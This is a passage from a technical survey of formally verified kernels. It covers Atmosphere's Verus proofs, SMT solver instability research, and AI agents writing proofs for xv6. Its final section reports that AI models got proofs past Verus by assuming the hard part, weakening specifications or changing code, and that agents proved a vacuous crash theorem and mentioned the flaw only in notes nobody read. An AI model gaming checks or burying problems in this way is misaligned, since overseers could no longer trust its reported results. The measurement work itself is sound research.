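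Trusted library functions and 53 lines of assembly code clear the memory. Their specifications state which addresses they have cleared, and the proof assumes this is correct. Verus proves that these address ranges together cover all of the stage's data. It doesn't prove that no copy of the secret remains elsewhere.

Gordon and Weinhold could keep the bootloader's design but had to rearrange some code. They split functions to make them easier to specify and made some general-purpose functions more specific. They replaced certain constants with functions because Verus didn't support that kind of constant. They also couldn't give permissions for variable-size byte ranges, which a verified memory allocator would have needed. In simulation, the last of the three stages ran 6.6% slower after these changes, while the other two ran slightly faster.

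Gordon and Weinhold found writing proofs in Verus intuitive and much like writing Rust. When a proof failed, they could insert a temporary assumption to see which fact was missing. Getting started was harder because they had to write a lot of boilerplate to mark library code as trusted. They think a tool could generate this boilerplate.

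## Atmosphere, a microkernel verified in Rust, 2023 to 2025

NrOS's developers used Verus on a page table, and VeriSMo's developers used it on a security monitor with few pointers. Atmosphere, written by the Mars Research group at the University of Utah, is a whole kernel with many lists and trees whose parts point to each other. It is a microkernel, so it handles processes, memory, interrupts, scheduling and messages, and leaves device drivers, file systems and network code to ordinary processes. The group compares it to the L4 family of microkernels, which includes seL4.

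Hyperkernel's designers removed loops and most linked structures so that a solver could check the kernel unaided. Atmosphere keeps both and relies on annotations in the code, so its proof is auto-active rather than push-button.

### What Atmosphere does that Hyperkernel doesn't

| | Hyperkernel | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | One | Several, with one at a time in the kernel |
| Threads | None | Several per process |
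| Who picks a new page | The process | The kernel |
| Mapping memory | One page-table step per call | A whole range of addresses per call |
| Kernel records | Fixed arrays | Lists and trees that grow while memory lasts |
| Reclaiming a dead process's memory | User space, one page per call | The kernel |

The two designs differ greatly in how a process maps memory. Hyperkernel needs a separate call for each level of the page table. In Atmosphere, a process makes one call with a range of virtual addresses, and the kernel finds the pages and maps them all. The specification requires that after the call, each address in the range has its own page, that all of those pages were free before the call, and that mappings outside the range are unchanged. The kernel's work depends on the size of the range, so no small constant bounds it.

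Processes exchange messages through kernel objects called endpoints. A message can contain numbers, pages of memory or access to another endpoint. Unlike processes in Hyperkernel, two processes in Atmosphere can use a message to set up shared memory.

Atmosphere also groups processes into containers. A container can create further containers, so they form a tree, and each container has a separate tree of processes inside it. Only the available memory limits the size of either kind of tree. Each container has a guaranteed amount of memory and set of processor cores, which it gets from its parent's share. Its memory must cover both what its processes use and the kernel's records of its threads and endpoints.

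### One flat map of permissions

Verus requires a tracked permission for every use of a raw pointer, so the developers had to decide where to keep these permissions. In Rust one would normally follow the shape of the data and have each container hold the permissions for its children. To reach a container deep in the tree, both the code and the proof would then have to go through all of its ancestors.

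Atmosphere instead keeps the permissions for all containers in a single map from addresses to permissions, with similar maps for processes, threads and endpoints. Containers have plain pointers to their parents and children, as they would in C. Before the code follows a pointer, it borrows the permission for that address from the map. Verus's doubly linked list already used such a map, but Chen and colleagues apply the idea to every recursive structure in the kernel.

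This also removes the ownership problem that was one reason Hyperkernel's designers decided against Rust. In Atmosphere, each system call borrows the entire kernel state, including the maps, while it holds the global lock.

The flat maps help the solver because they let the developers describe a whole tree without recursion. For the proof, each container has a path, which lists its ancestors from the root down. Here is a tree with three levels:

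```
R             path(R) = [ ]
└── S         path(S) = [R]
    └── T     path(T) = [R, S]
```

If each container held only the permissions for its own children, the natural condition would be recursive:

```
for every container n and every child m of n:
    path(m) = path(n) followed by n
```

This gives path(S) = [R] in one step and path(T) = [R, S] in two. A container 50 levels down takes 50 steps, and a proof that covers every possible depth requires induction. Verus supports induction, but a person has to write that part of the proof.

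With a single map, the condition can refer to any container directly:

```
for every container m and every position d in path(m):
    first d entries of path(m) = path(container at position d)
```

Positions count from 0. R's path is empty, so R needs no check. The other two containers need three:

| Container m | Position d | First d entries of path(m) | Container at position d | Path of that container |
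|---|---:|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | [ ] | R | [ ] |
| T | 0 | [ ] | R | [ ] |
| T | 1 | [R] | S | [R] |

If a bug reversed T's path to [S, R], the check at position 0 would fail, because S's path isn't empty.

The condition must also hold after the tree changes. Suppose T creates a child U with the path [R, S, T]. U's path matches T's at positions 0 and 1, so the condition holds there because it already held for T. Position 2 contains T, and the entries before it, [R, S], are T's path, so the condition holds there too. These two cases cover a new container at any depth, so the proof needs no induction.

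The condition isn't sufficient by itself, because it would also hold if path(T) were just [R]. Other invariants have to ensure that the last entry in a path is the container's actual parent. The flat condition at the last position is then the same as the recursive one.

For each container, the proof also keeps a set of all its descendants. When T creates U, the proof adds U to the sets of R, S and T. The paths and sets exist only in the proof, so updating them takes no time when the kernel runs.

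A complex invariant can still slow the solver down if every proof has to deal with it. Mapping memory, for example, uses up some of a container's quota but doesn't change the shape of the tree. Chen and colleagues therefore hide the definition of a well-formed tree inside one module. Proofs elsewhere can use the fact that the tree is well formed without giving the solver the definition. For a system call that creates a container, one proof shows how the call changes the kernel's records, and a separate proof inside the module shows that any such change leaves the tree well formed.

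### The page table compared with NrOS's

Page tables are a good test of the flat design because Atmosphere and NrOS both have one verified with Verus, with a similar amount of code. In NrOS, each level of the table owns the level below. In Atmosphere, the top of the table holds the permissions for all levels. Chen and colleagues verified both on the same server, using one thread:

| | NrOS | Atmosphere |
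|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 400 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 5,329 | 2,168 |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 13.3:1 | 4.4:1 |
| Verification time | 112 s | 33 s |

One of the hardest steps is proving that mapping a new page doesn't change any other mapping. In NrOS, this proof takes about 200 lines because it unrolls a recursive definition through the levels of the page table. In Atmosphere, it takes about 30 because the proof can refer directly to an entry at any level.

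Part of the overall difference is probably because the NrOS page table was its developers' first large Verus project and their proof also models cached translations. But the 200-line and 30-line proofs establish much the same fact, so comparing them gives good evidence for the flat design.

Atmosphere's page-table proof also has to account for other cores. The global lock keeps them out of the kernel, but they may be running threads of the process whose page table is changing, and the processor reads that table without taking the lock. A proof that covered only the state at the end of a system call would miss intermediate states that can affect those threads. Chen and colleagues therefore treat each write to the table as a separate step. A write to an upper level must leave the process's memory mappings unchanged, and a write to the last level must add or remove exactly one mapping.

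### Accounting for every page

Rust normally frees memory automatically when its owner no longer needs it, but Atmosphere frees kernel objects explicitly, as a C program would. One reason is that Rust doesn't prevent memory leaks, in which unused memory stays reserved, and these can happen when objects refer to each other in a circle. The developers also wanted the specification to state exactly which pages are free. Without that, the specification couldn't determine the result of a request for memory, as the proof of noninterference requires.

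The kernel has an array with a record for every page. Each page is free, mapped by at least one process, allocated to a kernel object, or merged with others into a larger page of 2 MiB or 1 GiB. Linked lists track the free pages. Hyperkernel's free list was only a suggestion, but Atmosphere's allocator takes its pages from these lists, so the proof has to cover them.

For memory that holds kernel objects, the proof establishes two facts:

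```
No overlap:   no page belongs to two objects
No leak:      pages that objects use = pages marked as allocated
```

Stating the first fact for every pair of objects would give the solver far too many cases. Chen and colleagues instead define, for each data structure, the set of pages that it and everything it owns occupy. Within the memory subsystem, they prove that the sets for different page tables don't overlap, then combine them into one set. They do the same for the process manager, which handles threads, processes, containers and endpoints. The top level of the proof then compares only a few large sets.

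Suppose the page tables occupy page 5 and the process manager's objects occupy page 8. A thread then creates an endpoint, for which the kernel takes page 9. The table shows the correct result and two possible bugs:

| | Page tables | Process manager | Marked as allocated | Both sides equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 5 | 8 | 5, 8 | Yes |
| Correct result | 5 | 8, 9 | 5, 8, 9 | Yes |
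| Kernel takes page 9 but builds no endpoint | 5 | 8 | 5, 8, 9 | No, page 9 has leaked |
| Kernel also frees page 8 by mistake | 5 | 8, 9 | 5, 9 | No, an object still uses page 8 |

The proof of the correct case is short. The allocator's specification states that page 9 was free and is now allocated. The specification of the function that builds the endpoint states that page 9 has been added to the process manager's set. Nothing else has changed, so the two sides are still equal.

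This simplicity wastes some memory, because every thread, process, container or endpoint takes up at least one 4 KiB page, however small its record is. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the kernel doesn't create many such objects.

### Two untrusted containers and a verified third

Complete isolation is rarely practical, since even programs that distrust each other may need to share a service. Chen and colleagues therefore proved isolation for a system with three containers. Containers A and B run arbitrary, unverified code. Each can communicate with a verified container, V, but not with the other.

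The proof counts the processes and threads in every container below A as A's own, and likewise for B. It relies on two invariants:

```
Memory:      no process of A maps a page that a process of B maps
Endpoints:   no thread of A has an endpoint that a thread of B has
```

If both are true before a system call by any thread of A or B, with any arguments, they are also true after it. The sets of descendants let the proof collect all of A's threads without walking down the tree.

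These invariants prevent sharing, but A might still send B a signal through the result of a system call. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues prove noninterference with conditions on single steps, as Nickel does. Their condition on outputs is weaker than Nickel's because it requires the same result only from identical kernel states, not from all states that look the same to the caller. Their other main condition makes up for this by requiring that a system call by A leave everything B can observe unchanged, including what B's own calls would return. Separate memory reservations help to meet this condition, since A can't use up B's share and so can't signal to B by taking the last free page.

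V needs its own proof because the kernel would let it break the isolation. If A sent V a page and V passed it on to B, A and B would share memory. The proof shows that V never does this, and that V releases all memory it received from A or B, even if the sender crashes. To keep the proof manageable, V has only one thread, which waits for messages in a loop and responds to them. A busy shared device driver would probably need several threads, and Chen and colleagues leave such proofs for future work.

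Someone who wants a different arrangement of containers would have to write new isolation invariants, prove that every system call preserves them, and verify any new container that others share. The proof that the kernel's code matches its specification would still hold, because it doesn't depend on A, B or V. If the containers don't communicate at all, the existing argument, minus the parts about V, is enough. Chen and colleagues expect proofs for other arrangements to look similar, but they have done only this one. NiStar's users, by contrast, can set a new policy with labels and don't need a new proof.

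*safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Rust microkernel, lists Atmosphere's guarantees as functional correctness, memory safety and freedom from memory leaks. It doesn't include noninterference, which seems reasonable because that property holds only with a particular set of containers.

### Effort and speed

The verified part of Atmosphere has 6,048 lines of code and 20,098 lines of specification and proof, a ratio of 3.32:1. Chen and colleagues presented a prototype in 2023, and the Mars Research project page still lists that version's ratio, 7.5:1.

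Most of the 20,098 lines are specifications. About 2,900 describe the system calls, and another 11,400 state invariants and the conditions on internal functions. The remaining 5,800 or so are proof steps and hints for the solver, slightly less than one per line of code. Hyperkernel has no such hints, and its specifications and invariants total 1,264 lines for a kernel of roughly the same size. Atmosphere therefore has about 16 times as many lines written for the verifier, but it is also a more capable kernel.

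The developers built Atmosphere three times. One person spent two months on a simple version, mainly to learn Verus. Two people then spent eight months on a rewrite, in which they first tried flat permissions and manual memory management. One person spent another four months on a third version, which reused half of the second version's code and added the container tree, larger pages and support for the isolation proof.

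Chen and colleagues say the verified code took about 14 months, which matches the sum of the three periods. If both people worked full time on the second version, the total would be 22 person-months. Elsewhere, the paper gives a year and a half for the verified code and 2 to 2.5 person-years for everything, including drivers, start-up code and test applications. All these figures are far below the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof and the 6 expected for a second such kernel. However, the Utah group started with a finished tool, and its proof does not extend below the source code.

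Verifying Atmosphere takes 15 seconds with 32 threads on a recent laptop, or 47 seconds with one thread. This is faster than compiling the kernel, so a developer can check the whole proof after every edit. On an older server with eight threads, verification took 1 minute and 7 seconds for Atmosphere and more than 12 minutes for VeriSMo.

VeriSMo has the lower proof-to-code ratio, at about 2:1. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to its simpler data and partly to its developers' choice to let the solver run longer so they could write fewer hints. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the verification time.

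These times are for rechecking a finished proof. Chen and colleagues don't report how long it takes to repair the proof after a change to the kernel. For the third version, one person needed four months for the new features and kept only half of the earlier code, which gives some idea of what a large change involves.

The verified kernel also runs fast. Sending a message to another process and getting a reply takes 1,058 processor cycles, compared with 1,026 on seL4. Mapping a page takes 1,984 cycles, compared with 2,650 on seL4, although the two kernels' calls aren't strictly equivalent. Chen and colleagues took these measurements inside a virtual machine.

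The developers also wrote a small web server and unverified network and disk drivers for Atmosphere. The server answered 99,400 requests per second, while Nginx, a widely used web server, answered 70,900 on Linux. The comparison favours Atmosphere because its server delivers only static pages and is linked directly to the network driver, while Nginx goes through Linux's general-purpose network code. Still, the result suggests that verifying the kernel didn't require making it slow.

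### Unverified code and unproved assumptions

Atmosphere's users have to trust Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler, part of Rust's core library and the hardware. They also have to trust about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust inside the kernel, half as much code as the verified part. This unverified code sets up interrupts, prepares each core, and configures the IOMMU, where a mistake could let a device overwrite the kernel. Another 172 lines of assembly handle kernel entry and exit, and an unverified boot loader prepares the machine.

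The proof contains assumptions. Verus had little support for changing data through a tracked permission, so the developers wrote 300 lines of code to do this, with 1,900 lines of specification that Verus accepts without proof. Another 700 or so lines are axioms about basic data types that were missing from Verus. One is that a sequence without duplicates still has none after an element is removed. Chen and colleagues say these axioms can be proved in the future.

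Unproved statements can turn out to be false. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, a set of proof tasks for testing AI models, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) examined code that Atmosphere's developers sent them in November 2025. In one file, 10 of the 13 lemmas had no proof, and five lemmas needed a corrected statement. One of these five stated that a sequence no longer contains its first element after that element is removed. This is false for [1, 1], but true if the sequence has no duplicates. In other files, 25 functions had specifications but incomplete proofs. Eight were empty, and the other 17 relied on one or two assumptions. An AI model later completed 33 of the 35 missing proofs.

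A false lemma can let the solver prove that faulty code is correct, because anything follows from a contradiction. Yang and colleagues report no bugs in the kernel's code, and some of the gaps may be in parts that the developers added after writing their paper. Chen and colleagues describe Atmosphere as "fully-verified", but this version of the code was not.

### Locking, timing and revocation

The global lock makes a core that needs the kernel wait until no other core is using it. This limits how well the kernel can use many cores. It also leaks information, because mapping a large region or ending a container with many processes can take long enough for programs on other cores to notice the delay. The noninterference proof doesn't cover such delays, or leaks through shared caches.

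Chen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the regions and splitting the calls that end processes and containers into smaller steps, as seL4 does. This would make Atmosphere's interface more like Hyperkernel's finite one, though the purpose would be to hide timing rather than to help the solver.

Another restriction is that a parent can take memory back from a container only by ending it. The developers chose this rule partly to make programs such as V easier to verify, since nobody can take V's memory while it runs. But if a container has sent a page to a container elsewhere in the tree, ending the sender doesn't bring the page back. Whoever sets up the system therefore has to control where pages can go, and may need a verified container like V to enforce this.

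### Heiser's classification

In the university lecture *seL4 and LionsOS*, Heiser (2025) still groups Atmosphere with Hyperkernel. A slide on automatic, "push-button" techniques lists both as recent examples of using SMT solvers to prove the correctness of "simple systems".

Atmosphere's developers wrote thousands of lines of hints and proof steps, so "push-button" doesn't describe it well. It is harder to say whether the kernel is simple. The verified part is about 70% as long as seL4's C code, and it has loops, linked lists and trees without a size limit. In 2018, Heiser objected that Hyperkernel's approach requires a finite interface. This objection doesn't apply to Atmosphere, whose interface isn't finite, but its developers had to give up full automation to achieve that.

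seL4's proof has gaps of its own. Heiser lists multicore operation, boot code and timing channels among the things it doesn't cover. Atmosphere's proof is for a kernel that runs on several cores, although the global lock spares it most of the difficulty.

In other respects, seL4 is more complex. Atmosphere's designers chose to leave out seL4's recursive revocation of single capabilities. This may be why Heiser still calls seL4 the only verified capability-based operating system, even though Chen and colleagues also describe Atmosphere's interface as capability-based. On some processors, seL4's proof also extends to the compiled binary. It is therefore fair to call Atmosphere "simple" compared with seL4, but grouping it with Hyperkernel understates how much more it can do. Its treatment of concurrency is also simple by newer standards. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware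 level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a proof of xv6 that covers fine-grained locking and interrupts inside the kernel, though not noninterference.

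## Why a small change can break a solver's proof

Atmosphere's developers can recheck their whole kernel in 15 seconds, but only if the proof still works. After changing verified code, developers have to rerun the check. If the change affects the kernel's behavior, they also have to revise its specification and invariants. And they may have to repair proofs that fail even though the code is correct.

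When a small change breaks a solver's proof, the failure is called proof instability. Renaming a variable or upgrading the solver can cause it. The solver then returns "unknown" or runs out of time, so at first the developer can't tell whether the code has a bug.

### How a solver chooses instances

A "for all" statement has infinitely many instances, so a solver has to choose which to use. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus guide this choice with triggers, which are patterns attached to each "for all". When a term that fits the pattern appears in the formula, the solver creates the matching instance.

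Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, illustrate this with a Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. Its loop has the following invariant, where ub is the bound so far:

```
for all j:   0 ≤ j < i   ⇒   a[j] ≤ ub        trigger: a[j]
```

To prove that an iteration of the loop preserves the invariant, the solver looks for a position k, no later than i, where a[k] exceeds the new bound. The term a[k] matches the trigger, so the solver creates the instance for k. That instance rules out every k before i, and the code that updates the bound rules out k = i.

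The example fits in 27 lines, but the real query has about 6,000 because Verus adds general facts about vectors and other standard types. Many of these facts have triggers too. The solver may stop without a proof if it misses an instance the proof needs, or run out of time if it creates too many useless ones.

### A harmless change that causes a time-out

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, found a tiny query that Z3 solves only half the time:

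```
A(0) or B(0)
for all x:   not A(x) and not B(x)            trigger: A(x)
```

The instance for x = 0 contradicts the first line, so the right answer is "unsatisfiable". The term A(0) fits the trigger, but to save work, Z3 ignores any part of a formula that makes no difference in the case it is exploring. If B(0) is true, the first line holds whatever A(0) is. Z3 then ignores A(0) and never creates the instance. The result depends on its first guess:

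| First guess | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A(0) is true | The trigger matches A(0) | Proved |
| B(0) is false | A(0) must be true, so the trigger matches | Proved |
| A(0) is false | B(0) must be true, so Z3 ignores A(0) | Unknown |
| B(0) is true | Z3 ignores A(0) | Unknown |

Now suppose the query also mentions f(0) and contains an unrelated rule, which comes from Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*:

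```
for all x:   f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)        trigger: f(x)
```

The instance for x = 0 creates two new terms, f(f(0)) and f(2). Both match the trigger, so the next round creates two instances and four new terms. Thirty rounds create over a billion instances. If Z3's first guess is lucky, it finds the contradiction in the first round and stops. Otherwise, it keeps applying the rule for f until it runs out of time.

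Names can affect the first guess. Z3 sorts the parts of an "or" in an order that depends on their names, and Dafny's settings make Z3 start with the leftmost part. Cebeci and colleagues traced a real failure to this combination. Z3 solved a Dafny query with every random seed they tried, but failed with every seed when they used a Dafny option that gives functions and variables standard names.

The programmer could fix the small example by adding B(x) as a second trigger. In a query of thousands of lines, the hard part is finding which trigger to change.

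### The Mariposa study

In *Mariposa*, Yi Zhou (not the Zhou who worked on VeriSMo), Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common instability is. They took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and made three kinds of harmless change: shuffling the order of the statements, renaming symbols, and giving the solver a new random seed. For each query, they made 60 variants of each kind and gave Z3 a minute per variant. They called a query unstable, roughly, if Z3 solved between 5% and 95% of its variants, or if the kinds of change gave conflicting results. The experiments took 578 days of processor time.

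With the newest version of Z3, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. Even this rate is a problem, because a project's proof is complete only if every query succeeds. The rate is probably higher for code under development, because developers usually fix the worst cases before they publish.

Shuffling exposed the most instability in the two projects where the paper compares the kinds of change. Dafny's instability test had long relied on new random seeds, which miss many of these cases.

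Solver upgrades often made queries less stable. Between two versions of Z3 released 11 months apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 changes between those versions and traced 192 of the 285 cases to two changes, each less than 25 lines long. Both affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or". Projects can avoid this by keeping an old solver, and F\*, another verification language, was still using a version about four years old.

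Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds let Z3 solve more queries but hardly reduced the proportion of unstable queries.

### Komodo in Dafny and in Serval

The study includes both versions of Komodo, the monitor that protects enclaves. Its original developers, who used Dafny, had called instability "the most frustrating recurring problem". The University of Washington group ported it using Serval, which restricts queries to decidable logic.

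| | Dafny version | Serval version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries | 2,054 | 773 |
| Unstable queries, newest Z3 | 103 | 4 |
| Proportion unstable | 5.01% | 0.52% |

The Serval port lacks remote attestation. Without the queries about that feature, the Dafny version's rate is 4.27%, still eight times the port's. The Dafny version also became much less stable with newer versions of Z3, while the port barely changed. The port's stability fits Hyperkernel's steady results with monthly versions of the solver. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other differences in features and proof goals may explain part of the gap, but this is the closest available comparison of the two methods on one design.

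But decidable logic doesn't guarantee stability. Cebeci and colleagues examined a quantifier-free query from TPot, a verifier for C code. Z3 couldn't solve any variant of the query within a minute because of a bug in Z3. After they fixed the bug, the query took less than a second. Mariposa had classified the query as unsolvable rather than unstable, so its instability rates can miss such cases.

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested queries from two kinds of tool that, like push-button verifiers, turn program paths into formulas. They changed each query only by shuffling its statements, and they used a different definition of instability. Z3 was unstable on none of a random sample of symbolic execution queries and on 1% of a hard sample. It was unstable on 8% and 29% of the corresponding samples from bounded model checking,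 which searches for errors within a limited number of steps. A push-button verifier may therefore be stable on easy formulas but become unstable as they get harder.

Auto-active proofs can be stable too. In the Mariposa study, only 4 of the 1,755 queries for vWasm, a sandboxing compiler written in F\*, were unstable. Its developers had worked hard to achieve this by limiting quantifiers, choosing triggers by hand and switching off the solver's reasoning about products of unknowns. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports no unstable queries among 363 for IronKV, a key-value store verified with Verus, and 5 among 1,472 for Splinter, a larger Verus project.

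Verus's use of ownership may help keep proofs stable, but ownership alone isn't enough. The Mariposa study compared two Dafny versions of another key-value store, one of which used ownership types. That version had been faster to verify, but it was only slightly more stable with the solver its developers had used, and both versions became less stable with newer solvers.

Push-button systems avoid most problems with triggers but restrict the system's design. Developers of auto-active systems have more freedom, but they must write hints and sometimes tune them for one solver version. With either method, resolving a failure may require an expert, as when compiler optimization slowed the proof of Komodo's port.

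### Remedies since 2023

Most of a typical query is irrelevant to its proof. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the Dafny and F\* projects it studied, the solver typically needed less than 4% of a query's statements. Keeping only those statements made 78% of the unstable queries stable.

It's impossible to know exactly which facts a new proof will need, so the group built a tool, Shake, to estimate them. Shake starts with the symbols in the goal, such as function names, and finds the background facts that contain any of them. It adds the symbols in those facts and repeats the search, so each fact gets a distance from the goal. A fact with a trigger counts as related only if the trigger's symbols have already appeared. Shake then discards facts beyond a chosen distance.

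This stabilized about 30% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41% on another solver, cvc5. The distance came from an earlier successful proof of the same query, so the method suits proofs that break after a small edit but doesn't help with new ones.

Another approach is to rewrite equivalent queries into one standard form, as *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, reports that this reduced instability by 20% on one set of program-verification queries but increased it by 76% on another and by 4% overall.

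Cazamariposas diagnoses one unstable query at a time. It compares a variant of the query that succeeds with one that fails and looks for "for all" statements with too many or too few instances. It then removes a suspect statement or adds the missing instances, and tests whether the query has become stable. In one Verus proof, it attributed the instability to a function from an unrelated library. The developer would otherwise have had to search the proof file's own functions and 27 imported libraries. The tool found repairs for 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87% of these repairs involved a single "for all" statement. A person still has to make the corresponding change in the source code.

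Cebeci and colleagues suspect that much instability comes from ordinary engineering faults in solvers and their settings. Of the 11 queries they studied, six failed because of bugs in Z3, which the researchers fixed, and two because of unsuitable settings. In the other three, triggers behaved as Z3's designers intended but not as users expected. The researchers didn't choose the queries systematically, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

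Their 2026 paper fixes a more general fault. To stop endless chains of instances, solvers give each term a depth, which is 0 for terms in the original query and grows with every instantiation. Verifiers set a maximum depth, and expensive rules can add more than 1. Suppose the maximum is 3, and a proof needs to apply a cheap rule to f(2):

```
f(0) → f(1) → f(2)     two cheap steps, depth 2:       next step allowed
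f(0) → f(2)            one expensive step, depth 3:    next step blocked
```

Z3 could reach f(2) either way, so whether the proof succeeded depended on the search order. The new method lowers a term's depth when the solver finds a shorter route. The group tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 queries chosen for being unstable. "Unknown" results fell from 489 to 29, but time-outs, the most common failure in this test, fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. Z3 has included the change since version 5.0, so users benefit without changing their proofs.

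Sundance is a more radical proposal, a new solver with 13,612 lines of code, compared with Z3's 519,367. It leaves out features that verifiers rarely use, partly to make failures easier to understand. It also produces a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer that another program can check, so users wouldn't have to trust the whole solver. Within a minute, it solved 90% of a set of Verus queries set aside for testing. The remaining 10% would make it hard to adopt for an existing kernel.

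### More hints or more time

VeriSMo and Atmosphere show what developers can trade within Verus. Chen and colleagues counted the lines of both and verified them on the same server, using one thread:

| | VeriSMo | Atmosphere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code | 7,915 | 6,048 |
| Lines of specification and proof | 16,101 | 20,098 |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 2.0:1 | 3.3:1 |
| Verification time | 61 min 24 s | 3 min 29 s |

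At Atmosphere's ratio, VeriSMo would need about 26,000 lines of specification and proof, 10,000 more than it has. VeriSMo's developers set longer time limits for the solver. If that explained the whole difference, the longer limits would have saved 10,000 lines in exchange for nearly an hour of processor time per full check. The real saving is probably smaller, because VeriSMo's data structures are also simpler.

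This can be a reasonable trade for code that seldom changes, especially since the check takes only about six minutes on 32 cores. It's less attractive for code that people edit every day. Slow proofs may also be more fragile, since Evans and colleagues found that queries that took longer on average also tended to vary more in solving time, even relative to that average. VeriSMo's developers wrote fewer hints, but they could have to repair more proofs later as a result.

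### Upkeep of seL4's interactive proof

Interactive proofs are less prone to this problem because their steps are written down. Isabelle's automatic tactics search for parts of a proof, but Isabelle doesn't have to rediscover the whole argument after each edit. The maintenance work that the seL4 team reported in 2009 seems to have come mostly from changes in what had to be proved. Adding the single-use reply token, for example, took about a person-year because it broke assumptions throughout the proof. With a solver, someone would still have had to find new invariants, though the solver might have handled more of the steps that followed from them.

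The available figures don't show which method takes less work to maintain overall. The seL4 figures give the working time for a few examples from one team, while Mariposa counts unstable queries, not the hours people spend on them. Cebeci and colleagues needed several person-days per query, after months of training, but they were looking for root causes. A developer who only wants the proof to pass may find a hint much sooner.

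## AI agents that write kernel proofs

Push-button verification was meant to avoid the years of labor that seL4's proof took. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) returned to interactive verification but had AI agents write the proof. In 102 days they verified xv6, the small Unix-like system that Hyperkernel's designers had started from, without first redesigning it for a solver.

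### How an agent gets a proof accepted

An agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. To write a proof, it reads the code and the specification, proposes proof steps, and runs a checker such as Rocq or Verus. If the checker reports an error, the agent revises the proof and tries again. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a Verus proof right on the first attempt in only 3% of tasks but eventually finished 81%.

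The checker accepts only valid steps, so nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof, but people still have to make sure that it has proved the right thing. An agent can get a proof past Verus by assuming the hard part, weakening the specification or changing the code. Without a tool to detect such tricks, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When Yang and colleagues gave the models the tool and told them to use it, every rate fell below 1.5%.

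A badly stated theorem is harder to catch. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents proved that xv6's files survive a crash, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents. Rocq accepted the proof because it was valid. The agents had mentioned the problem in their notes, a long document that the researchers hadn't read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

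### What the xv6 theorem covers

This version of xv6 runs on RISC-V processors and has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It offers ordinary Unix system calls, runs on several cores, and takes interrupts while kernel code is running. Its in-kernel file system uses a log to recover from crashes.

The theorem is about the compiled binary running on a model of a whole computer. The processor part of the model comes from the RISC-V organization's formal description, written in the Sail language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the shared memory, a disk, a console, an interrupt controller and power failures. The model's steps are smaller than instructions, so one core can change the page table while another is halfway through looking up an address.

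On this machine, the kernel maintains its invariants whatever order the cores and devices act in, and whenever the power fails. The researchers then verified several user programs, including the shell, and proved what can appear on the console:

| What the user does | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| Types `echo hello world` | The only possible response is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors |
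| Writes "again" to a file, reboots, and searches the file for "a" | The search finds "again" |
| Runs an unverified program in a sandbox | The kernel stays intact, but the console may show anything until the next reboot |
| Overwrites the shell's program file | The kernel stays intact, with no promise about the console |

The sandbox is a small version of Linux's seccomp that the researchers added to xv6. It blocks six system calls, including those that open files and kill processes. The confined program can therefore change files only through descriptors it has inherited.

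To prove that the kernel stays intact, one must cover every program that anyone might run, which the proof does by induction on processor cycles. In each cycle, an unprivileged program's instruction either changes only state that belongs to that program or causes a trap, which starts the kernel's verified handler. The case analysis revealed that a RISC-V program can put its core to sleep, which is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core.

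The theorem covers only safety, meaning that nothing forbidden happens. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. They haven't proved liveness, for example that every process eventually makes progress. They also haven't proved noninterference, so a sandboxed program might still learn what other programs are doing. The proofs of NiStar and Atmosphere address such leaks, at least those that don't involve timing.

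Users also have to trust the model. The researchers ran 77 tests on it and compared the results with those from an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. In one case, the modeled disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The researchers corrected the model and then had to revise the proof of the disk driver.

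### Ownership, locks and compiled code

Several cores can interleave their steps in far too many ways to consider one by one. The proof avoids this by using concurrent separation logic, which tracks who owns each piece of memory, much as Verus does with tracked permissions. Suppose a lock protects a shared counter:

```
acquire(lock)         this core receives ownership of the counter
count = count + 1     allowed, because this core owns the counter
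release(lock)         this core gives the ownership back
```

No other core can own the counter while the second line runs, so the proof of that line can ignore the other cores. Each function has its own proof of this kind, and a general theorem combines these proofs into a result about all possible interleavings.

The method also exposes missing locks, including one that was a real bug in xv6. When xv6 cleaned up a finished process, it changed the record of the process's parent while holding the process's own lock. But a different lock protects that record, so the proof couldn't establish ownership of it and couldn't continue.

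Because the proof is about the binary, nobody has to trust the compiler, but the agents have to follow whatever the compiler does. At one point, xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360, the size of a process record. Division is slow, so the GCC compiler replaces it with a shift and a multiplication:

```
360 = 8 × 45
M × 45 = 1                    in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around
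distance / 360 = (distance / 8) × M
```

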